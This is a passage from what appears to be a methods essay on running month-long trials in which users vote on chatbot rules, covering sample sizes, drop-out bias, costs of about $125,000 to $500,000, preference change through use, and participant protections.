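| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 | Two groups, two votes each | 1,100 | 2,200 |

Comparing people's first answers with their own later votes can require even fewer people. If 10% switch from yes to no and 5% from no to yes, about 460 people are enough to detect the 5-point fall in yes answers. Halving the difference to detect roughly quadruples the sample needed.

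A developer could also put several rules to a vote and carry out the result for only one, chosen at random, as long as it explained this beforehand. Fitzgerald favors such partly real stakes as a way to make experiments affordable. He also points out that researchers have mostly tested how these stakes affect averages, so it isn't clear that the stakes preserve the difference between two options.

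### Drop-outs, cost and ethics

A month-long trial is practical. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed it. At that rate, a developer would have to recruit about 2,470 people for 2,200 to finish. Paying them $15 an hour for 20 ten-minute sessions would cost about $125,000. Paying participants in the four-group version would cost about $500,000 if it ran for as long.

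Drop-outs could hide the effect if people who dislike a rule are more likely to leave. Suppose 1,000 people try the refusal rule and support falls from 80% to 75%, leaving 750 supporters and 250 opponents. If 40 supporters and 70 opponents leave before the vote, 710 of the remaining 890 people support the rule, or about 80%, and the results show no fall. The developer should therefore let people stop using the chatbot and still vote, and pay them for voting. Assigning people to the advisory or binding vote only at the end also helps, because earlier drop-outs then can't make the two groups different.

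People's preferences may change through use as well as through learning. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human afterwards. Those participants chose immediately after the conversation, so the researchers also ran a month-long study with OpenAI to look for a more lasting change. A vote held after weeks of use could also reflect habit as well as a better understanding of the rule. Repeating the vote a few months later, after participants had spent time away from the chatbot, would show how much of the change lasted.

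The developer would also have to protect participants. Someone in the refusal condition might need urgent medical information, so the chatbot should always direct emergencies to a poison line or an ambulance, and participants should be able to leave the condition immediately. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent and monitored participants throughout. The trial still could not test rules that risk serious harm, and people outside the trial whom a rule might harm would have no vote. The developer should offer only rules it is willing to run for the full three months, because otherwise the votes would again be hypothetical.
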